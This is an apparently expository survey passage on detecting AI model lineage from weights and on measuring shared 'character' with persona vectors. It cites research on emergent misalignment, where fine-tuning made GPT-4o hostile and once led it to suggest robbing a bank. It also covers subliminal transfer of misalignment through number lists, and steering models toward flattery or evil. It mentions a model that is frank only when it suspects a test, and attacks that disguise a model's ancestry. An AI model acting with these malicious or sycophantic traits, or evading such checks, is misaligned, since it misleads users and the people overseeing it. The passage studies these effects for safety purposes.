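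A lineage fingerprint is a set of numbers, computed from a model, that the model's descendants inherit and other models lack. The weights can serve as one, but only while the neurons keep their order. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the hidden neurons of four public fine-tuned models, which leaves the models' outputs unchanged. The cosine similarity between each model's weights and its parent's fell by more than 93%.

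### Quantities that survive relabelling

HuRef avoids this problem by multiplying matrices together so that the relabelling cancels. In the earlier example of query and key weights, the invertible matrix $R$ drops out of their product:

$$(W_QR)(W_KR^{-\top})^\top=W_QW_K^\top.$$

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that HuRef turns products of a model's weight matrices into a short vector, and then into a picture that people can compare by eye. A cryptographic proof lets the owner show that this fingerprint is genuine without publishing the weights.

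Spectral methods use a matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space along perpendicular directions. Reordering or rotating the coordinates doesn't change them. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compute the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. For each type of matrix, they list the norms layer by layer and correlate the two models' lists, stretching the shorter one if the models differ in depth. They then average the correlations over the types to get a score they call Trace.

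Trace was compared with several earlier methods, including AWM, which matches the layers of two models and applies CKA to their attention weights instead of their activations.

| Relationship | Pairs | AWM | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 27 | 0.0003 to 0.008 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Same series, mostly different sizes | 10 | 0.0007 to 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Same pretrained model | 20 | at least 0.997 | at least 0.997 |

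Two sizes of Qwen can share a recipe without sharing any weights, so a score near zero is correct for a measure of descent. Chen, Shang and Liu nonetheless consider it a weakness of AWM that it can't separate models of the same series from unrelated ones. The score of 0.67 is for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company, and it suggests that Mixtral inherited some of Mistral's weights. Trace seems to respond partly to the recipe, and it is less stable than the other methods in some cases. After the researchers added noise that they meant to be harmless, its score for two sizes of Gemma fell from 0.62 to 0.03, while AWM's didn't change.

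HuRef gave scores of at least 0.996 to models with the same pretrained parent and between −0.1 and 0.1 to nearly all the independent pairs. The exception was Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, which scored 0.385. The reason isn't clear, but a single odd score like this could lead to a false accusation of copying.

*REEF* uses ordinary CKA on activations, which can also be high for separately trained models. On Thakur and Khoury's small language models, a related pair had a higher CKA than an unrelated pair only 86% of the time.

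### One test from weights to verdict

Thakur and Khoury's own method, the centered residual signature, uses only weights and takes four steps:

1. For each block, multiply the MLP's incoming weights by its outgoing weights, ignoring the nonlinearity between them: $M=W_1W_2$. The order of the neurons cancels, because $(W_1P)(P^\top W_2)=W_1W_2$.
2. Subtract the average diagonal entry from the diagonal: $R=M-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}I$, where $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $I$ is the identity matrix.
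3. Compute the cosine between $R$ for every block of one model and $R$ for every block of the other, giving less weight to blocks with an unusually weak diagonal. Pair up the blocks so that the total is as high as possible. The lineage score is the average over the pairs.
4. Score the reference model against independently trained models of the same shape. The highest of these scores is the threshold, and a suspect that exceeds it counts as related.

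The second step is needed because training gives the products of unrelated models a similar diagonal. Suppose that the residual stream has two coordinates and that one block gives these products in a parent, its fine-tuned child and an independent model:

$$M_{\text{parent}}=\begin{pmatrix}-3&2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{child}}=\begin{pmatrix}-3.1&1.9\\0.1&-1.1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{other}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\2&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

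The cosine between the parent and the independent model is 0.55, although they are unrelated. The average diagonal entry is −2 in both, and subtracting it leaves

$$R_{\text{parent}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_{\text{other}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose cosine is exactly 0. The child's cosine with the parent is about 0.999 after the same subtraction. In real small language models trained from different starting weights, the subtraction lowered the average cosine from 0.027 to 0.0015.

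Thakur and Khoury then applied the test to Llama 2 7B and ten public models of the same shape:

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Fine-tuned as an assistant | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Long further training on code | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Independent | 0.0004 |
| Six others | Independent | at most 0.00005 in size |

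The threshold is therefore 0.0004, and all three descendants score well above it. The statistical guarantee is much weaker than that margin suggests, because with seven independent models for comparison, the p-value cannot fall below 1/8, however high the suspect model scores.

### How strong the benchmark results are

Thakur and Khoury also ran controlled tests in which they knew every model's ancestry. The first used 52 pairs of small MLP networks, 30 of them related. The second used 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters, 21 of them related. The descendants had gone through fine-tuning, compression or pruning, which sets some weights to zero. The unrelated models were either independent or distilled from the reference model, starting from new random weights.

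The score separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in both tests, with an AUC of 1.0. In the language models, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, after pruning 70% of the weights, and the highest for a non-descendant was 0.004. A larger test with 159 pairs of MLP networks, 75 of them related, also gave perfect separation, but the margin was narrower (0.58 against 0.20), probably because those networks were only 48 coordinates wide and chance similarity is higher in narrow networks.

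The 45 pairs of language models come from only three reference models, and the 159 pairs of MLP networks also come from three. The tests were also easy, since the plain cosine between weights reached an AUROC of 1.0 in the first two tests as well. The signature does better than cosine only when someone has rearranged the neurons.

These tests need both models' weights, and Thakur and Khoury's test also needs the models to have the same depth and width. The score is symmetric, so it doesn't show which model came first. A determined person can sometimes disguise a model's ancestry, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of independence when someone had a motive to hide the connection.

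### Traces of the random starting weights

Two models that start from the same random weights and train on different data share an ancestor, even though that ancestor was untrained.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) show that an untrained transformer already predicts some tokens more often than others. They gave random strings of tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters. For 10.2% of the strings, the most likely next token was the same one, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. With another random seed, the most common prediction was a different token. The effect was much weaker, though still detectable, in a small model built like Llama 2.

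They attribute the preference to the architecture. The nonlinear function in each MLP treats positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the activations for all inputs towards a common direction. Attention strengthens this effect by averaging over the positions in a text. The random weights determine the direction, and the preferred tokens are those whose output vectors lie closest to it.

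Li and colleagues report that traces of these preferences persist through training. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them as a fingerprint that can distinguish identically trained models with different seeds. It argues that most earlier tests examined lineage after fine-tuning, when it is considerably easier to detect.

The seed also affects the text a model writes. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a classifier can tell apart the outputs of models that differ only in their starting weights or only in the order of their training data. These differences seemed to shrink as training on the same data approached a trillion tokens, so the seed may still be detectable in the weights after it no longer is in the text.

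### A disputed lineage

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published a comparison of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. As Bin Adil and Aamir recount, the group computed the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer and correlated the two models' layer-by-layer values. The correlation was 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models and usually above 0.9 for derived ones. The group presented this as evidence that Pangu was derived from Qwen, which Huawei denied. The analysis then disappeared from its public repository, and no neutral party could rerun it.

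Later measurements suggest that 0.927 is weaker evidence of descent than it first seemed. Chen, Shang and Liu applied the same method to their 27 independent pairs. Fifteen scored above 0.7, and five scored above 0.927, including Llama 3.1 8B with Mistral 7B at 0.952. The correlation alone can't establish descent, but these results don't clear Huawei either, since a derived model would also score high. A measure that gives unrelated models scores near zero would have been much more useful here.

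### Merged models and family trees

Developers often merge models by averaging their weights, which works best when the models were fine-tuned from the same base model. A merged model has several parents, so a score for its relation to one of them leaves out the others. Bin Adil and Aamir try to recover how much each parent contributed to the merged model.

Their tool, modelDNA, samples weights from the same positions in every model. If $x_0$ is the shared pretrained model's sample, $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the parents' samples and $y$ is the merged model's, it finds the proportions $\beta_i$ that best fit

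$$y-x_0\approx\sum_i\beta_i\,(x_i-x_0).$$

Subtracting the shared starting point exposes the differences between models, as it did with activations in the previous section. Suppose the pretrained model is $(10,0,0)$ and its two fine-tuned versions are $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$. After the subtraction, a merged model at $(10,\,0.6,\,0.4)$ is clearly 60% of the first and 40% of the second.

modelDNA did well on merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, the true proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. In NeuralPipe-7B, the proportions change from layer to layer, and the curve modelDNA recovered for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published one.

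The tool still did not classify Monarch as a merge, because mixing the parents explained only 22% of what the best single parent left unexplained, below the 30% cutoff. The cutoff is set there because adding an irrelevant second parent can explain about 25% by chance. The fit also depends on including the true parents among the candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

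In tests of simple descent, modelDNA perfectly separated 13 related pairs from 107 unrelated ones and always ranked the true parent first. The paper describes this as "no errors at this scale", which seems right with so few related pairs.

MoTHer and Model Atlas, two earlier projects that Bin Adil and Aamir describe, reconstruct family trees from the distances between models' weights. Distances alone don't always determine the tree. If model B lies between A and C, B could be the parent of both, or A could be the parent of B and the grandparent of C. These methods therefore also need assumptions about how weights change from parent to child. Undocumented merges are also a problem, because a merged model has more than one parent and a tree allows only one.

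### Long training and new shapes

CodeLlama's score of 0.336 is far above the threshold, but it shows that evidence of descent weakens with enough further training. With even more training, a model might keep no detectable trace of its parent.

Chen, Shang and Liu measure such drift by comparing the main directions of the two models' weight matrices. As they increased the share of a small instruction dataset used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B from 10% to 100%, the model's similarity to the original fell from 0.976 to 0.889. The similarity between Qwen3-4B and its official reasoning version was only 0.184. But this score averages the three least similar of 256 directions in the three least similar layers, so it doesn't mean that 82% of the model changed. Their Trace score for the same pair was 0.999.

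Changing a model's shape can hide its ancestry from a test that can't match up the corresponding layers. SOLAR-10.7B is a 48-layer model that its developers built by extending a 32-layer one. modelDNA found no match for it because the tool compares layers in order and doesn't check for inserted ones. Partial inheritance can be detected when the layers do correspond. Thakur and Khoury copied some blocks of one small network into another with the same number of blocks, and their score rose with the share of copied blocks.

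### Resemblance without descent

In distillation, by contrast, a student with a new architecture and new random weights can learn its teacher's behaviour without inheriting any weights. In Thakur and Khoury's language models, distilled students had an average lineage score of 0.002 with their teachers, about the same as independent models. However, the students weren't very good imitations. They agreed with their teachers' top prediction 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more than independently trained models did. The score doesn't use behaviour, so it should stay low for a better imitation too, but the experiment didn't test one.

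DeepSeek made its distilled reasoning models by fine-tuning several Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own model, R1. A weight test would trace the distilled models to Qwen or Llama and miss R1, even though they learned their style of reasoning from it. Someone interested in a model's style might reasonably consider R1 the more important ancestor.

A test based on outputs can make the opposite mistake, because shared training data can apparently make unrelated models look related. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 prompts to each of 32 models and compared the 20 tokens that each model favoured in a layer near the end. Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, had an average overlap of 0.48. The average was 0.39 for models paired with the pretrained models they came from, and 0.22 for pairs with no known relationship. After a correction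 for shared vocabulary, the first two averages were 0.35 and 0.33. Each comes from only three pairs, but in a further comparison of final outputs, the recurrent RWKV models, trained on the same text as Pythia, overlapped with the Pythia models as much as those models did with each other.

### Traits that pass only between relatives

Ancestry can also affect which traits a model picks up from its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and about 60% of the time afterwards.

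The number lists could also pass on misalignment. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, its lists made some of the student's answers misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, but the researchers report that both started from the same initial weights. The number lists therefore don't seem to contain hidden information about owls that any model could learn from.

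Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that suggests why. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction $J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

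$$\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta=\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

So, to this approximation, imitating the teacher never moves the student against the teacher's change and usually moves it partly along that change, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its derivatives are then different and the gap between the two outputs also reflects every other difference between the models.

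The theorem covers one small step and doesn't show how far the student moves. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the student sees sampled text rather than the teacher's full outputs. Cloud and colleagues came closer to the theorem's conditions in a small experiment with handwritten digits. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student classified more than half of real digits correctly if it and the teacher had started from the same weights, but the transfer failed if they had not.

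This is good evidence that shared ancestry can matter to traits, but it also shows that models with the same ancestry can have different traits. The owl-loving teacher and the untrained student had the same weights, and so would get a perfect score on a lineage test, yet their preferences differed. Shared ancestry changes how easily a trait can spread. A successor fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on its predecessor's outputs might absorb traits that no one could find by reading those outputs, whereas a successor with a new pretraining run would probably learn mainly what the text expresses.

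## Comparing only the parts that carry character

A successor model can start from its predecessor's weights, keep most of its features, and still flatter users when its predecessor would have answered frankly. The tendency to flatter may depend on one of the thousands of directions in the residual stream, so a similarity index computed over all of them would barely reflect the change.

### How a trait gets lost in the total

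Suppose ten directions in activation space hold 9.9% of the variance each, and two models agree on them perfectly. The remaining 1% lies along a direction for flattery, and the models' positions on it are completely unrelated. Linear CKA weights every direction by its variance, so the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10\times 0.099^2}{10\times 0.099^2+0.01^2}=\frac{0.09801}{0.09811}\approx 0.999.$$

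Total disagreement about flattery lowers the score by 0.001. The formula squares the variances, so a direction with a tenth of the variance counts a hundredth as much.

Real models may use more of their activations for character than this. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) derived a set of directions from hundreds of roles that they had three models play. These directions accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the models' ordinary replies to chat users. But these figures cover every kind of persona, and probably some content that happens to vary along the same directions. If a quarter of the variance were unrelated between two models, spread evenly over ten directions, and the shared part were spread evenly over ten others, CKA would still be 0.90.

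Reversing a trait doesn't lower the score. Suppose the two models agree on flattery too, and their later layers produce flattery when the flattery coordinate is positive. We then flip the sign of that coordinate in the successor's activations and leave its later layers unchanged. The flip is a reflection, so CKA is exactly 1. But when a user shares a bad poem, the predecessor is frank because its coordinate is −2, while the successor's is +2 and it calls the poem a masterpiece. If we had also flipped the weights that read the coordinate, the two models would behave identically. The activations are the same whether or not we flip those weights, so no index computed from them can distinguish a harmless relabelling from a reversed trait.

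A uniform shift is just as hard to detect. Researchers often steer a model by adding the same vector to all its activations at one layer. CKA centres the activations, which removes the added vector. The steered and unsteered models therefore have a CKA of exactly 1 at that layer on the same texts, even if the steered model now recommends crimes.

### What whole-model similarity does predict

CKA can still predict something about how models act together. As mentioned earlier, Potter and colleagues found that pairs with higher CKA cooperated better but produced less novel work. To estimate the size of these effects over 276 pairs, they fitted the following equation for each of four cooperative games and four creative tasks:

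$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\epsilon_{ij},$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the result when models $i$ and $j$ work together, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ absorb how well each model does with partners in general. The table shows the estimated effects for CKA measured on Wikipedia text.

| Game | Result | Change as CKA goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the partner's secret word | Correct guesses | +88.2% |
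| Pay into a pot that grows by 30% and benefits both players | Final assets | +34.8% |
| Demand a share of $1, with nothing for either player if the demands exceed it | Final assets | +29.9% |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess | Score | +4.5% |

No pair covered this whole range. Correct word guesses rose by about 66% from the least similar pair to the most similar. The effect on the last game was small, probably because it has a single equilibrium, in which both players always choose 0 and neither gains by switching. At least one model chose 0 whatever its partner did. Among the creative tasks, variety fell most for haiku, where ten attempts contained about 3.4 fewer distinct poems as CKA went from 0 to 1. Quality showed no clear trend in any of the four tasks.

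In the two games about money, CKA still predicted the results after Potter and colleagues accounted for how far apart the players' choices were. This suggests that similar models don't cooperate better only because they make similar choices. CKA also remained the strongest predictor of cooperation after the team controlled for model family, tokenizer, size and whether a model was playing itself. That effect was only 0.06 standard deviations over the observed range of CKA, but it's hard to compare with the percentages because the analysis pooled games with very different payoffs.

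For the developer, a high CKA might therefore mean that the successor and its predecessor would work well together, but not necessarily that they have the same character, especially since the link was strongest in the early layers.

### Extracting a persona vector and testing it

To measure a trait directly, researchers need to know where in the activations to look. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, which needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language:

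1. Prompt the model to produce some responses that show the trait and some that don't.
2. Average the activations within each group and subtract, which gives the persona vector $v=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}$.
3. Steer the model by replacing each activation $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ as it writes, and check whether the trait gets stronger when $\alpha$ is positive and weaker when it is negative.

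If flattering replies have an average activation of $(4, 1)$ and frank ones $(1, 1)$, the persona vector is $(3, 0)$. Steering with $\alpha=0.5$ then moves an activation of $(2, 5)$ to $(3.5, 5)$.

Without the last step, the vector could represent almost anything that differs between the two groups. For example, flattering replies may contain more exclamation marks, so a vector for exclamation marks would separate the groups quite well. Steering along it would add exclamation marks but probably wouldn't make the replies more flattering.

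Researchers can also project a model's ordinary activations onto the same vector to monitor whether a trait becomes stronger, for example during fine-tuning.

### The direction of the default assistant

Lu and colleagues applied a similar method to whole roles instead of single traits. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. They used another model to judge which responses fitted the role, then averaged the activations over those responses to get the role's vector. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal directions were enough to explain 70% of the variation among its role vectors.

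To compare these directions across models, the researchers computed the cosine between every role vector and a given principal direction in each model, then correlated the resulting lists between models. Like RSA, this doesn't require the models' coordinates to match. For the first direction, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 for pairs that included Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and neither model's direction resembled Gemma's.

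The first direction runs from fantastical roles, such as bards and leviathans, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' default assistant persona lies near the second end. Lu and colleagues therefore define an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. They tested it by steering:

- Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.
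- Steering towards the assistant made the models much less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When steered with an assistant's axis, two base models more often described their job as that of a therapist or consultant, and less often as a religious calling.

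A developer couldn't conclude much from finding the same axis in a successor, since three models from different companies have it too. It would be more useful to compare the traits closest to each model's default assistant, which included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" for Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" for Llama. Distance along the axis is also too crude a measure of character. The roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but playing a demon made Qwen give more harmful answers.

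### Moving traits from Llama to Qwen

A persona vector from one model has no meaning in another model's coordinates, so someone has to translate it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with the dictionary that they had trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They extracted persona vectors for three traits in Llama and, for each vector $v^{\text{Llama}}$, found the set $S$ of the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the same latents' directions in Qwen:

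$$v^{\text{Qwen}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_{i\in S}w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos\!\big(d_i^{\text{Llama}},\,v^{\text{Llama}}\big).$$

Finally, they rescaled the result to the original vector's length and used it to steer Qwen. All three traits appeared in the sample responses.

| Trait | Cosine with the closest latent | Llama when steered | Qwen when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Excessive agreement and flattery | Excessive agreement and flattery |
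| Evil | 0.35 | Dark and nihilistic | Manipulative and predatory |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Invented Nobel Prize winners | Invented Nobel Prize winners |

The low cosines count in the method's favour because they mean the dictionary did not already contain the traits as single latents. But they also make it less certain what the translation carried over. The latents closest to the hallucinating vector responded to formal writing, corporate or legal language, and numbered lists. Steering may therefore have pushed Qwen towards confident official prose, and the invented prizewinners may have been a side effect. Sample responses aren't enough to tell. A fairer test would score many responses and compare them with responses steered along a random mixture of shared latents.

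If we accept the transfers, they show that both models can express the traits, but not whether either model has them. Neither Llama nor Qwen is normally evil, and both needed steering to sound that way. Likewise, if a developer moved a flattery vector from the predecessor to the successor and got flattery, they would learn only that the successor can flatter. To find out whether it has the trait, they would need to measure how far the successor's unsteered activations lie along the vector's direction, and on which inputs.

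### A small change with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the reverse case. The models before and after fine-tuning are almost the same inside, yet one is helpful and the other malicious. The best-known example is the version of GPT-4o that became hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. One of their models, trained only on bad car advice, suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

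To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and steered the original model with each one. Ten latents had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The strongest responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others represented kinds of sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The latent's average activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

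Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including bad ones. A persona that gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens that persona, and the model takes on its other behavior too. Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Because a reward contains far less information than a written answer, this also suggests that the persona was already in the model.

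The change can be very small. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training only a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix $W$. Such an adapter replaces $W$ with $W+ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors, so it can change the matrix's output only along one direction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change was also easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 steps reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

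Later studies support much of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its responses misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

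The features could still have been an after-effect of the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It then compares interventions on these directions with interventions on the same number of random directions.

It is less certain that nothing else changes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its personas distinct. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its answers in other roles. If the assistant still became harmful, that would suggest its persona can shift without this wider damage.

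### What a character-specific index would need

These methods provide most of the components for an index of shared character. The index would need a list of traits, inputs that elicit those traits, and a causal test in each model.

The list could start from the 240 traits that Lu and colleagues used, or from the Big Five personality dimensions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes ten persona vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each dimension. Any such list will leave out traits that nobody thought of. When the models are closely related, a dictionary can help find some of them. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activity had risen on the fine-tuning data, without using any prompts designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100.

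The choice of inputs matters because a model's persona depends on the conversation. In Lu and colleagues' simulated chats, the models stayed close to the default assistant when asked for help with code or writing, but moved away from it in emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Two models could therefore look equally steady on coding questions but behave very differently towards a user in distress.

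The index also needs a scale that works in both models. For one trait, let $m^+$ and $m^-$ be a model's average activations over replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and let $v=m^+-m^-$. If $h$ is the average activation over a new reply, its position on the trait is

$$s(h)=\frac{\langle h-m^-,\,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}.$$

The average reply without the trait scores 0, and the average reply with it scores 1. Each model's scale is based on its own replies, so the two models' coordinates don't have to match. Researchers should sort the replies by what they say, not by the prompts that produced them. Otherwise, a uniform shift towards flattery could move both averages as much as the individual replies, and the scores wouldn't show it.

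For the causal test, researchers would steer each model along its own vector and rate how much the trait changed. As a control, they would also steer each model along random vectors of the same length. The table gives an invented example for flattery.

| Measurement | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Position when a user asks about code | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position when a user shares a bad poem | 0.2 | 0.2 |
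| Position when a user insists on a false belief | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Change in rated flattery after steering | +30 | +29 |
| Change after steering along a random vector | +1 | +1 |

Steering has nearly the same effect in both models, so a transfer test would probably succeed. The positions reveal that the successor, unlike its predecessor, gives in to users who insist on something false. They would also reveal the reversed trait from the earlier example, because the two models would get very different positions for the same bad poem.

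The developer would need to see each trait's score separately, or at least the scores of the traits that matched worst, because an average over all traits could hide a serious mismatch in one. If 239 of 240 traits matched perfectly and honesty didn't match at all, the average would be 0.996, and the index would be nearly as insensitive to the mismatch as CKA.

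## Could a similarity measure be a criterion of shared character?

Suppose an index scores every trait separately, and a successor model matches its predecessor on all of them. The match might be a criterion of shared character, meaning that sharing a character consists in matching this way, or it might only be evidence, a reason to believe that the two models share one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* illustrates the difference with fingerprints. If a criminal's fingerprints are just like yours, a court may rightly conclude that you are the criminal. But being you doesn't consist in having those fingerprints, because you could survive without fingers and someone else could have the same prints.

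If a similarity index were the criterion of shared character, a successor that passed would have its predecessor's character by definition, however it behaved. Users might later find that the successor flattered them when its predecessor had not. This would count against the index only if the index were treated as evidence of shared character rather than as the criterion.

Sharing a character doesn't require being the same individual. The encyclopedia separates the question of whether someone still exists from the question of whether she is still the same sort of person. We might say that a woman who survived an illness is "a different person" afterward, meaning that she is no longer the same sort of person. The developer is asking whether the successor is the same sort of model as the predecessor, since they are plainly two models.

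### An argument for a mechanistic criterion

Someone who thinks that a similarity measure could be a criterion can argue from three premises:

1. A model's character consists in the mechanism that produces its conduct.
2. Some measure tracks whether two models have the same mechanism.
3. A non-arbitrary threshold on that measure separates the same mechanism from different ones.

It would follow that two models share a character exactly when their score is above the threshold.

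### Is character a mechanism?

The best reason to accept the first premise is that character should explain conduct. If "flattering" only means that a model tends to flatter, then calling the model flattering doesn't explain why it praised a bad poem. A mechanism would explain it. We also seem to distinguish people this way. One shopkeeper gives the right change because he is honest, and another because his customers might count it. Even if they acted alike for years, we would still say that their characters differ.

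On the dispositional view, two people differ in character if they would act differently in some situation, such as serving a customer who can't count. Likewise, a model that is frank only when it suspects a test differs from one that is always frank. If two models would act alike in every possible situation, it is hard to say what difference in character remains. Dispositions can also explain behavior. Loi argues that a character explains a pattern of responses if it supports predictions about new cases, and that otherwise "character" merely redescribes the pattern.

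Loi also gives the main objection to the premise, that different mechanisms can produce the same character. A guitarist who plays new solos in the style of David Gilmour has the style, though her brain and training differ from his. Another model could likewise reproduce Claude's way of deciding what matters in a message.

A defender of the premise can reply that the two guitarists do share a mechanism if we describe it abstractly enough, perhaps as a set of principles for choosing notes. That may be right, but the argument then depends on how abstract the description should be. A mixed view of character could require both the right conduct and the right kind of internal cause, much as Goldstein and Levinstein examine both dispositions to act and internal representations in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* The internal requirement would still need the other two premises.

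### When are two mechanisms of one kind?

Medicine offers some support for the second premise. Two patients with the same cough can have different diseases, because doctors also classify illnesses by what has gone wrong in the body. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that the bodily mechanism behind a disease makes its symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together. One mechanism might similarly make a model's flattery, vagueness and reluctance to disagree occur together. The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o is a possible example, since this single direction affected many kinds of misconduct.

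Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention plays a role in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type and where one mechanism ends and another begins, and that we can't eliminate this role.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. The components that make a model refuse a request may not be the ones that make the refusal polite. We therefore can't say which components belong to the mechanism of a model's character until we list the conduct it should explain.

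Whether two systems share a mechanism also depends on how finely we describe it. Biologists summarise protein synthesis as DNA → RNA → protein, and at that level of detail bacteria and humans share a mechanism. If we add how human cells cut and rejoin the RNA, the mechanisms differ. Similarly, the small networks that learned modular addition may all combine partial clues, but they seem to compute the clues in different ways. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that philosophers of mechanism haven't yet supplied the standards for causes, parts and levels that their accounts rely on.

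Experiments can give us a reason to split one kind into several. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* discusses the patient H. M., who could no longer form new memories of facts and events after surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides, but could still read and write. Neuroscientists use such cases to argue that memory is several kinds of thing. The paper distinguishes two varieties of realisation and accepts this argument for only one, so finding several mechanisms doesn't always justify a split. If removing some attention heads from a language model stopped it from praising bad poems but left it agreeing with false beliefs, we might similarly stop treating flattery as one trait.

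The best reply to Craver is that convention only determines which question we ask. Once the developer has chosen flattery as the phenomenon and picked a level of detail, whether the two models match is a matter of fact. This seems right, but it weakens the conclusion, because two models could then share a character for one developer's purposes and not for another's.

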